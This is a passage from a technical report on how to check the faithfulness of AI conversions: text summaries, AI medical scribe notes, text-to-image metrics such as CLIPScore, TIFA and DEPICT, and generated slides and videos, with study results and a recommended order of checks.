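Five people then reviewed 50 summaries by R1, chosen from articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. They found hallucinations in 46, of which 33 were benign. For example, R1 had added that a television show was South Korean, which is true but wasn't in the article. Simple model judges agreed with the reviewers on only 14 to 17 percent of R1's summaries, while HHEM agreed on 88 percent. Vectara takes this as evidence for its classifier, but the sample made the test easy, since a program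 that flagged every R1 summary would have agreed with the reviewers on 92 percent.

How bad R1 looks therefore depends on whether benign additions count as errors. In conversions they usually should, as another of Vectara's examples shows. An article reported that police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man. R1 wrote "cannabis", and Vectara treats the addition as correct. But in a news summary, that word specifies what an identifiable suspect was arrested over, which the article did not.

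Later results don't support a general rule. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.65 percent) and a newer R1 (9.78 percent) have lower hallucination rates than GPT-4o (15.85 percent). FaithJudge tends to pass benign additions, which may partly explain why its results differ from HHEM's. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compares GPT-4.1 with three reasoning models on eight collections of texts. One of the reasoning models, GPT-5, had the highest average faithfulness, but letting a reasoning model reason more didn't reliably help and sometimes made its summaries less faithful. The scores come from SummaC and a similar classifier, AlignScore, which did poorly in Tamber and colleagues' tests, so the averages should be treated with some caution.

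An experiment outside summarisation suggests a possible explanation. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that extended reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 2.8 to 1.1 percent on facts it could read directly from the text, but raised them from 19.7 to 24 percent on questions about what would cause what. Most conversions rely on reading facts from the text, so reasoning could help with them as long as the model doesn't start explaining the source, though this is a guess based on a different task. Anyone choosing a model would do better to test it on their own documents, with and without extended reasoning, than to rule out a whole class of models.

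### When a source's opinion becomes a fact

Reporters often need a document that draws on many others, such as a memo on the arguments in a court case. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on this kind of work. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They gave each tool 10, 100 or, if it accepted that many, all 300 documents, and asked five questions, from the broadest, about the main arguments for a ban, to the narrowest, about specific testimony in particular cases.

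Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The samples were small, with hallucinations in 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers and 10 of the other tools' 25. One person did all the marking, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. The authors call their findings directional.

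The tools seldom invented names or figures, but they described a document as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that, and they turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. The second error is the same shift of attribution as in the kitchen fire example. A quick fact-check is likely to miss it because the dangers do appear in the source. Someone checking such a memo has to ask who made each judgment in it. A claim list will reveal the error only if it keeps the senator's name with the claim.

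### Medical notes drafted from conversations

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. Researchers have studied this conversion more closely than most others, partly because an error can lead to the wrong treatment.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), doctors in a pilot at a Californian health system in July and August 2024 reviewed 356 draft notes on their own patients. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented content in 11.5 percent, and things that were said but wrongly included or attributed in 9.3 percent. In one draft, a spouse's anxiety medication was listed as the patient's. About 5 percent of the drafts had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The doctors relied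 mostly on their own knowledge of the visit, usually within a day, so the figures leave out errors they had forgotten or overlooked.

In a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The scores cover organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gap is a loss of faithfulness. The rating scale may also be unreliable. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is a perfect match).

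Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations, some acted and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error on most passes, and found 5,898 candidates that it rated important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The team estimates that the 618 surviving candidates represent about 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one. At least one candidate survived in 31.3 percent of the notes.

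Some of these errors could harm patients. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors may need to give for a heart attack. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations, where they could not have happened. One patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital would often supply the name and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8 percent.

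One error didn't fit any published category. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the thumb spica as applied. All the examples come from this one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

This error is hard for an automatic check to catch because the transcript does mention the splint. A classifier that compares the note with one transcript sentence at a time may count the proposal as support and miss the correction that follows. A claim list written line by line has the same weakness. For any conversation, the list should reflect what the speakers had settled on by the end and include each retraction as a separate claim, such as "The patient does not get a thumb spica." Police reports drafted from body-camera audio need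 the same care, because witnesses also correct themselves.

### How the reviewing instruction changes the error rate

The figure of one note in three depends on how strictly the reviewing models judged candidate errors. Fox and colleagues had told them to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. To test the effect of this instruction, the team had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidates and the same evidence and settings. This time they told it to keep any candidate, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note was filed.

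| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates confirmed (percent) | Notes with a confirmed error (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8 | 54.8 |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Strict | 10.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient toward the candidates | 79.0 | 96.5 |

The new instruction alone raised the share of confirmed candidates from 9.3 to 79 percent. Changing the reviewing model had a smaller effect but still doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference.

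Two clinicians checked samples of the results, and their judgments mostly supported the higher count. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, so the strict rate may be too low. But people may also tend to agree with an error that has been flagged for them, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

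The instruction also changes which errors are counted. Under the strict instruction, the reviewers confirmed 32 percent of the candidates about wrong doses and measurements, which can be checked against the transcript, but only 6 percent of those about omissions, which require a judgment about what belongs in a note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had rejected ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether that counts as an omission depends on who reads the note, since a pharmacist who looks only at the medication list won't see an allergy mentioned under family history.

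This may explain why published studies of scribes disagree so widely. Omissions make up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but 23 percent in their own. When they instead count the notes that contain omissions, the disagreement mostly disappears. Omissions appear in 15.4 percent of their notes and 18 percent of Taylor's.

Whether errors are counted per sentence or per note can change the rate as much as the instruction does. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes. If a note has 25 sentences and errors fall at random, that rate means about 31 percent of notes contain at least one hallucination, which is close to one note in three.

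An error rate for a conversion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the reviewers were, what instructions they followed, what unit they counted in, and what kind of source was converted. This applies to Vectara's leaderboard and the newsroom study as much as to scribes. A vendor and a hospital can report error rates that differ severalfold for the same product.

Comparisons between products are safer when one reviewer applies the same instruction to all of them, but the ranking can still depend on which instruction is used. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates confirmed was four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the second and third scribes swapped places. A buyer who wants to rely on a ranking should check that it holds under both. The lenient instruction is better for a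 doctor about to sign a note, because it flags everything worth correcting and a false alarm takes only a moment to read.

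## Checking pictures and graphics made from text

A program can compare two texts word by word, but to check whether a picture shows that "The lift in Building B will be closed", it needs a model that handles both images and text. Researchers have built three kinds of automatic score on such models. The first measures how similar the picture and the text are overall, the second is based on the answer to a single question about the whole text, and the third is based on the answers to many small questions.

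All three usually compare the picture with the prompt given to the image generator. In a conversion, the prompt is often a model's rewording of the source, so a picture can match the prompt perfectly and still be unfaithful to the source. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to expand its prompts before generation but judges every picture against the original wording. A conversion check should likewise judge the picture against the source's claim list.

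### One number for the whole picture

The oldest of these scores still in common use comes from *CLIPScore* (2021), which presented it as a way to judge captions of images. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns the text into one list of numbers and the image into another, and its training places the lists of matching pairs close together. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

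CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the list for the text and v is the list for the image. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and the formula treats negative values as 0.

These lists capture which things appear much better than how they fit together. "A brown dog and a black cat" gets almost the same list as "a black dog and a brown cat". *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match) between CLIPScore and human ratings on GenAI-Bench, a collection of 9,600 rated pairs of prompts and images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics with human ratings in eight categories, such as colour, counting and spatial arrangement. CLIPScore came first in none of the categories, and no other metric came first in all of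 them, though the pictures came from old generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

VQAScore, from 2024, replaces the comparison of lists with a question to a vision-language model:

VQAScore = probability of "Yes" to "Does this image show [prompt]?"

The model reads the whole sentence, so it can take word order and negation into account. The score also improves with a better model. When Ramos and colleagues replaced the original 2024 model with the small Qwen3-VL-4B and changed nothing else, the correlation on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.55 to 0.63. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it reached 0.70. But a checker can't tell from a VQAScore of 0.6 which part of the picture is wrong.

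### Many small questions

*TIFA* (2023) made the result easier to interpret by splitting the prompt into questions. A language model writes the questions and their expected answers, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture.

TIFA = questions answered as expected ÷ all questions

For the prompt "a lift with closed doors and a sign that reads 'closed'", the questions might be whether there is a lift, whether its doors are closed, whether there is a sign, and whether the sign reads "closed". If the picture has no sign, the last question makes no sense, yet a model may still answer yes. DSG, published in 2024, therefore arranges the questions in a dependency graph. The question about the wording depends on the one about the sign, and if the sign is missing, both get zero.

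*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) found that TIFA and DSG did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a difficult set of errors that image generators had made naturally.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with their GenEval 2 benchmark, replaces each right-or-wrong mark with the probability the model assigns to the expected answer.

Soft-TIFA = mean of the probabilities of the expected answers

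Suppose three of the four answers about the lift have a probability of 0.95, and the fourth has a probability of 0.10 because the sign has the wrong word on it. The arithmetic mean is 0.74, which estimates how much of the prompt the picture satisfies. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together) is 0.54. It falls further when one answer has a low probability, so it is the better guide to whether the whole picture is right.

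Kamath and colleagues measured how often each score ranks a correct picture above an incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the rate was 94.5 percent for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4 percent for VQAScore and 91.6 percent for TIFA. But Soft-TIFA scores are too high to be read as pass rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 out of 100, while people found only 31 percent of its pictures fully correct.

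The age of the judge also matters. The first GenEval, from 2023, used an object detector trained on ordinary photographs. Its scores for the generators of the time were within about 3 points of human judgment. By 2025 it was failing good pictures, and it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low. In one picture the detector missed a dining table; its training photographs usually showed dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. VQAScore has a milder form of the problem. Kamath and colleagues tried it with three judges of different ages, and each agreed less with people on pictures from generators newer than itself. Soft-TIFA was less affected, possibly because small questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image.

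CLIPScore and the original versions of TIFA and DSG now serve mainly as baselines. Newer methods still rely on questions about the image, but they use probabilities and recent vision-language models.

### When the correct answer is no

As commonly used, Soft-TIFA and DSG have a serious flaw because they treat yes as the correct answer to every question. The lift email includes a request that couriers not leave deliveries at reception. A program that turns this into a question will probably produce "Is there a delivery at reception?" The answer for a faithful picture is no, which would be marked wrong.

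DEPICT removes the fixed expectation. A vision-language model answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from the text alone, and the method scores how far the two answers agree. If t is the probability of yes from the text and v the probability of yes from the picture, and each probability of no is the remainder, then:

Agreement = t × v + (1 − t) × (1 − v)

Suppose the faithful picture gives a yes-probability of 0.10 and the text gives 0.05. A fixed rule that always expects yes scores the picture at 0.10, while agreement scores it at 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. Now suppose an unfaithful picture shows parcels piled up at reception and gives a yes-probability of 0.90. The fixed rule scores it at 0.90, while agreement scores it at 0.14. On this claim, the fixed rule therefore gives the higher score to the picture that would lead couriers to do the wrong thing.

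DEPICT then weights each question by how clearly the text answers it, measured as the gap between the probabilities of yes and no. The reception question gets a weight of 0.90, while a question the text doesn't answer gets a weight near zero. Finally, it averages the result with VQAScore, because small questions can miss the overall context.

Ramos and colleagues compared the methods using the same judge, Qwen3.5-27B, for each. The first three columns give correlations with human ratings. The last column gives accuracy on NegBench, where the method has to pick the correct caption for a photograph from four options, and many captions describe what is absent. Random guessing would give 25 percent accuracy.

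| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | NegBench (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7 |
| Agreement alone | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3 |
| DEPICT (agreement and VQAScore) | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9 |

The rise from 19 to 88 percent comes from the agreement rule alone, because the questions were identical. But the result is only slightly better than that of VQAScore, which reached 85 percent with a single question containing the whole sentence, including the "no". DEPICT's advantage in matching human ratings is also small, and only the gain on GenAI-Bench is statistically clear. DEPICT takes roughly half a second per picture, about five times as long as VQAScore. Because one model gives both answers, a false assumption that affects both can look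 like agreement.

A simpler remedy for a checker with a claim list is to write the expected answer beside each question. The checker can also phrase every question so that "yes" means the picture is right, such as "Is reception free of deliveries?" DEPICT's method is most useful when software writes the questions and nobody has time to read them.

### Testing the scores on known errors

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show which errors a score misses. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of drawings in which one is known to be more faithful to the text. The drawings are vector graphics, which consist of drawing instructions instead of pixels, so the researchers could delete one wheel or recolour one hat without changing anything else. For other errors, such as a reversed spatial relation, a model generated both drawings.

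The controlled part of the test has 1,842 pairs covering eight kinds of requirement. Half compare two pictures with one description, and the rest compare two descriptions with one picture. Four similarity-based scores, including CLIP's, each identified the right candidate in at least 78.9 percent of the pairs about which object appears. None got more than 67.2 percent on spatial relations or on matching attributes to objects, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The following results are for pairs of pictures.

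| Requirement | CLIP (percent) | VQAScore (percent) | Large model judge (percent) | SVGFaith-Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Attribute on the right object | 62.8 | 95.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Spatial relation | 45.5 | 82.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Count | 61.2 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 98.1 |
| Negation | 84.6 | 100 | 98.4 | 92.7 |

The team's own method, SVGFaith-Score, resembles Soft-TIFA with a softer version of DSG's graph. For example, if the probability that a sign is present is 0.2, the method multiplies the score for the sign's wording by (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 0.6, instead of setting it to zero.

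The other part of the test has 1,327 pairs of drawings from six generators, and people chose the more faithful drawing in each pair. SVGFaith-Score agreed with the final label on 88 percent of pairs, about as often as an individual annotator did (87.5 percent). The team had reviewed pairs on which several metrics disagreed with the annotators, then reversed 12 labels and removed 25 pairs, which may have slightly raised the metrics' scores. The large model judge rated each drawing from 1 to 5 and gave both drawings the same rating in 18 percent of pairs. It rarely preferred the wrong drawing, but a five-point scale is too coarse to separate similar ones.

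All ten methods were less accurate when a stronger generator had produced the less faithful drawing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the more faithful drawing in most of its comparisons, and SVGFaith-Score was right on 95 percent of those pairs. On the 31 pairs that Claude lost, SVGFaith-Score was right 52 percent of the time. The large judge's accuracy fell from 88 to 19 percent, and CLIP's fell from 83 to 29 percent. The sample of losses is small, and near-ties count as failures. The large judge preferred the wrong drawing in only 4 of the 31 pairs and gave equal marks in 21. Accuracy dropped in the same way when GPT-5.4 lost.

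Liang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Polished drawings may score higher because of their style, but the losing drawings may also have contained subtler errors. Either way, the overall score is least reliable when a good generator makes a mistake, and a person is also most likely to miss those mistakes. It's safer to compare a plain drawing with a polished one question by question.

### How often generators get everything right

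GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each prompt combines 3 to 10 elements, which can be objects, attributes, counts or relations. The best generator of late 2025 was Qwen-Image with expanded prompts. People judged it correct on 85.3 percent of the elements but on only 35.8 percent of complete prompts. This gap is roughly what one would expect if errors were independent. With an 85 percent chance of getting each element right, a generator would get all of a six-element prompt right 38 percent of the time.

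Newer image generators also fail more often as prompts add requirements. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested them on simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with a set number of objects and one, three or six logical constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". Gemini 3 Pro Image satisfied 85 percent of the prompts with one constraint, 48 percent with three and 20 percent with six. GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58, 20 and 0 percent. Many of its failures were counting errors, since it reached 83 percent on single constraints when the number of objects didn't matter. The tests used low-cost settings and only 25 prompts at each of the two harder levels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline is steep for both models. This suggests converting text into several simple pictures rather than one crowded one.

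Some prompts contradicted themselves, and the models had instructions to return an empty scene for these. Gemini did so for 23 percent of them, and GPT-Image-2 almost never did. An image generator therefore can't be relied on to flag an impossible date in an email, such as "Monday 10 March".

Abraham and colleagues also tested the automatic scores, measuring how often each one ranked a correct picture above an incorrect one. On pictures from two weaker open models, Soft-TIFA and a model judge did so 80 to 92 percent of the time. On pictures from Gemini and GPT-Image-2, the range was 54 to 68 percent, close to guessing. CLIPScore was near chance for all four generators. The weaker models made obvious mistakes such as missing or deformed objects, while the stronger ones might only reverse a relation. Soft-TIFA and the judge both ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one would probably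 do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Soft-TIFA's 94.5 percent on GenEval 2 holds for the newest generators, since that test included pictures from generators as old as 2022.

LogicVal's own check reached 88 to 98 percent. A detector lists every object with its colour, shape and position, then a logic program tests whether the list satisfies the prompt. This works because the scenes contain only three shapes and eight colours. Checking images of an office or a street would need a much better detector.

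### Numbers in infographics and charts

In an infographic, a wrong number usually matters more than a wrong object. People can still use a notice about a lift closure if it shows the wrong kind of door, but not if it gives the wrong end date. As with text, such an error barely changes an average score.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses prompts with requirements close to those of an infographic, including exact quantities, instrument readings and legible text. The prompts also require other difficult things, such as correct perspective. Under strict marking, a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. *GenOlympiad* tests both image generators and language models that write web page code to draw the picture.

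| System | All prompts (percent) | Text (percent) | Quantity and precision (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 65.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 62.2 | 24.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) | 23.9 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 13.2 |

Hu and colleagues chose the 801 prompts to be as hard as possible, so an ordinary six-word notice will go wrong far less often. The comparison between systems is more useful. Code did best on both text and quantities, but its pictures looked worse. GPT-6 Astra's scored 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, and GPT-Image-2.5's scored 5.51. Hu and colleagues attribute code's advantage on text and quantities to the language models' stronger reasoning. A chart's figures also remain in the code, where a program can compare them exactly with the source. It makes sense to draw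 charts and place text with code, and to use an image generator only for illustrations without words or numbers.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt also more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, but the rewrite can add details that weren't in the original prompt.

Asking a vision-language model directly is an unreliable way to check quantities in a picture. Hu and colleagues asked a model 117 hard questions about pictures, such as how many dice there were, and its answers matched people's 68.4 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5 percent when the model drew a box around each object, or a line along a pointer, and confirmed that the mark was in the right place, and a short program did the counting and measuring. When the model could not place the marks properly, the team withheld the score. In a conversion, a person should check such cases.

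A traditional character-recognition program is safer than a vision-language model for reading text in a picture, at least when the lettering is plain, because the model may silently correct the misspellings that the check should find. Someone can then compare the program's transcript with the claim list character by character.

In a chart, the shapes need checking as well as the labels. If the axis starts at zero, a bar labelled 40 should be twice as tall as one labelled 20. A chart can also require data that the source doesn't have. The email says that the closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6. To draw one bar per floor, the model would have to invent three numbers, and readers will take these forced details as facts, unlike the colour of the lift doors. The only faithful option is a single figure for all three floors, with "about" beside it.

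### Additions that no question covers

A generator might draw the closed lift correctly but add smoke behind the doors and a contractor's logo on the wall. TIFA, DSG, Soft-TIFA and SVGFaith-Score take all their questions from the prompt, so none of the questions cover the smoke or logo, and these additions change the score only if they change an answer. CLIPScore and VQAScore process the whole image, so an extra object may shift their results. But neither formula has a penalty for additions, and the image still matches the prompt because it shows a closed lift. DEPICT combines two scores that share this weakness. In the terms used for text, these methods measure coverage but not the support rate.

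There are exceptions when the prompt sets a limit. LogicVal states how many objects each scene must contain, so an extra cube counts as an error. A checker can also turn the list of forbidden details into questions whose expected answer is no, such as "Is there smoke?" and "Is there a company logo?" *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a similar check for unrequested visual styles, which uses the same four yes-or-no questions for every picture, whatever the prompt.

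A fixed list finds only the additions that someone thought of in advance. Finding the rest means starting from the picture. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) have a model list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, then write questions about that list. Their questions concern image quality, such as distorted or implausible objects, but a checker could compare the same kind of list with the source. Each item would then be supported by the email, a harmless detail that the picture had to include, or something that a viewer would wrongly think the email claimed. A related approach is to write a new caption for the picture and compare it with the source, but the caption can lose or invent details too.

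Additions also survive when people use these scores to choose among several pictures. Kasaei and colleagues describe systems that generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, and others that train the generator on the score. Neither process removes added smoke if the smoke doesn't affect the score. A score used to select a picture is also weak evidence that the picture is good, because selection favours candidates that the judge overrates. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* therefore reports results from a second, independent judge that answers the same questions. Anyone who lets software pick the best of several pictures should use a different model for the final check.

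### A recommended order of checks

The order below starts with the errors that are cheapest to find and most likely to make a picture unusable.

1. Read all words and numbers in the picture with a character-recognition program and compare them with the source. For a chart drawn with code, compare the figures in the code as well. One wrong date, amount or name is enough to reject the picture.
2. Turn each vital claim that the picture should show into a question, with its expected answer written beside it. Ask whether an object is there before asking about its colour or position, and reject the picture if any of these answers is wrong.
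3. For counts, bar heights and pointer positions, have the model mark the objects on the picture, check the marks, and let a program count or measure.
4. Ask about each forbidden detail. Then list everything visible in the picture without looking at the prompt, and look for support in the source for anything a viewer would take as a fact.
5. If several pictures pass, use DEPICT or VQAScore with a recent model to rank them. A high score should never overrule a failure in the earlier steps.
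6. Before publication, have a person compare the chosen picture with the source, paying particular attention to spatial relations and additions, even if the picture looks polished.

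## Checking slides, audio and video made from documents

A narrated video combines text, pictures and sound, so the checks for text and pictures both apply. The combination also needs checking, because viewers take in everything at once and a picture can change the meaning of the sentence it accompanies. In December 2025 Amazon withdrew AI-generated video recaps because they contained errors.

### From document to finished video

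Most systems build a video in stages, each with its own typical errors. A language model writes a script from the document, other models make the slides or shots, a speech model reads the script aloud, and software edits the pieces together.

| Stage | What it can drop | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Hedges, attributions, opposing views | Claims that make a smoother story |
| Slides or shots | Qualifiers that don't fit on a slide | Faces, uniforms, rooms and other forced details |
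| Voice | Emphasis on a word such as "may" | Urgency, cheerfulness or menace |
| Edit | Shots or sentences cut for time | A false link between a sentence and the picture shown with it |

*Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) introduces PaperTalker, a system that turns research papers into recorded talks. One model writes the slides from the paper. A vision-language model then writes the narration from images of the finished slides, noting where the viewer should look during each sentence. Other models turn these notes into cursor movements, the narration into speech in the author's voice, and a portrait into a talking head. Because the narration comes from the slides, a caveat missing from the slides will usually be missing from the narration too, so the checker has to compare both with the paper.

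### Narrated slides and generated footage

Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026, makes slides, audio and video from documents that users upload. It had more than 30 million users when the name changed, according to *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026).

NotebookLM's first videos, in July 2025, were narrated slides. According to Google's *What's new in NotebookLM*, they combine new visuals with images, diagrams, quotes and numbers from the user's documents. In March 2026 Google added "cinematic" videos with generated animation. *Generate your own Cinematic Video Overviews in NotebookLM* (Aykroyd, 2026) describes Gemini as a creative director that makes "hundreds of structural and stylistic decisions" and refines its own work for consistency.

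A checker can compare a chart on a slide with the original in the document, but a generated shot of a street or a courtroom has no original, so the two need different checks. Almost everything in the generated shot is forced detail. Like a generated photograph, it can make viewers believe that a camera recorded the event.

Users can reduce this problem only in the Explainer format, where adults can choose a visual style, such as watercolour or whiteboard, that makes it obvious the images weren't filmed. Google's *Generate Video Overviews in Gemini Notebook* lists two other current formats, Cinematic and Short, which don't offer this choice.

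Since October 2026, users have also been able to review the plan for a slide deck or video before the tool produces it. They can, for example, add a summary at the start or change the order of scenes (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini Notebook adds review step before rendering slides and videos*). This is a good time to compare the plan with the claim list, since a video can take more than 30 minutes to produce. Google advises users to enter all their feedback at once, because they can't change the plan after they select "Proceed". The finished video still needs checking, because it may contain wording and pictures that weren't in the plan.

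Gemini Notebook's audio summaries, called Audio Overviews, are simpler to check, since most of the work is comparing a transcript with the source document. Someone still has to listen, because a transcript doesn't show whether the voice made a routine notice sound alarming. Google recommends these summaries for people who are multitasking, and they are likely to miss a hedge stated only once.

### Five reporters judge videos of their own stories

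Google launched the 60-second format on 30 June 2026 (Pulse 2.0, 2026). The following month, Straight Arrow's *Google's new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos* described a test with five news stories. Staff at the news site gave the tool a link to each story, with no instructions about content, and asked the reporter who wrote it to judge the video. Two of the five reporters worked for Straight Arrow.

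The reporters mostly found the videos informative and often accurate. Keaton Peters, who had spent two months on a story about Texas ranchers and a planned power line, was impressed by how well the video explained one technical question. But all five reporters found places where the videos departed from their stories.

| Departure | Story | What the reporter found |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Settlements over abuse in New York prisons | The narration described a man as 20 years old, which was his age when his imprisonment began. |
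| Unsupported addition | A blogger who texted a lewd picture of Shrek to a state senator | The narration added that the senator had blocked the blogger and that two officers had arrested him. |
| Unsupported addition | A dispute over begging in Dover, Delaware | Residents pushed "aggressively" and "desperately" for a new ordinance. |
| Omission | The end of a federal loan programme for solar power | The video left out the end of the loans, which was the news, and every counterargument. |
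| Omission | The blogger | The video gave one of the three parts of a legal test for protected speech. |
| Shift of attribution | The ranchers | The experience of people at one ranch became a general truth, with no sign that the power company disputed it. |
| Shift of emphasis | The ranchers | The technical question replaced land rights as the subject. |
| Fabricated pictures | The blogger | The video showed state troopers in images that were not real. |

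Most of these errors are in the narration, so a claim-by-claim check of the transcript would find them. Each claim needs its context. For example, the video would pass a check against "He was 20" but fail one against "He was 20 when he entered prison". Mark Keierleber, who wrote about the blogger, wondered whether the two officers were a hallucination or came from another source. Either way, the detail is unfaithful to the document, even if it is true.

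The narration claimed that the politician "didn't just block the blogger" but filed a formal complaint. The story mentioned no block, and the model seems to have invented one to complete the "not just X but Y" pattern that language models often use. The first half of such sentences is worth checking, because it is easy to read as mere build-up.

The pictures also changed the mood. Keierleber thought stark black-and-white footage made his story look like a hard-hitting investigation. Kennedy Sessions, who wrote about the prison settlements, called her video "spooky". It showed a barred window and a hospital bed under a tattered sheet, yet she felt the narration removed any discussion of who was responsible for the harm. A reviewer who only listed the objects in the pictures would miss both problems.

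The test shows that these errors happen when someone uses the tool in the most ordinary way. It can't show how often they happen, because Straight Arrow chose only five stories itself and one person judged each video. Reporters know what a short version has lost and may mind it more than viewers would. Straight Arrow also didn't compare the results with one-minute videos made by people, and two of the reporters acknowledged that people also struggle to fit such stories into a minute. The missing loan programme is harder to excuse, since naming it takes one sentence.

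### Tracing the claims on slides

Larger tests replace the reporter with a model judge. The slide test by Zhao and colleagues scores faithfulness as the share of claims that the source supports, on a scale of 10. On long documents, NotebookLM scored 7.47 for coverage of the key points but only 3.88 for faithfulness, so the judge found support for fewer than four in ten of its claims. Slides made by people scored 9.39 for coverage and 10.00 for faithfulness. The judge may miss some support when it has to search more than a hundred pages, but the perfect faithfulness score for the human slides suggests that this doesn't explain most of the gap.

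Three annotators with experience in slide design still ranked NotebookLM's long-document slides second among nine systems for overall quality. Kimi, which had the highest faithfulness, came fourth. This fits the concern that people miss errors in a polished deck, though the annotators saw only five cases for each kind of input.

Scores for general quality have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged slides that Manus had made and scored them again.

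| Damage | Change in general quality (percent) | Change in the score for that kind of error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deleted or corrupted | −5.9 | −12.8 (faithfulness) |
| Content from several sources removed or poorly combined | −0.2 | −11.8 (coverage of the sources) |
| Visuals altered or replaced | −5.8 | −35.8 (agreement between visuals and text) |

The last score gives each visual a full mark if it supports the text on its slide, half a mark if it is only related, and none if it is decorative. That is too strict for many conversions, because a harmless drawing of a lift doesn't make a notice unfaithful. A separate score checks whether redrawn charts keep their values, labels and relationships. NotebookLM scored 6.00 on it and people scored 8.50, so charts need checking even when the rest of the deck looks right. None of these scores covers narration or timing.

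### Quizzing a viewer

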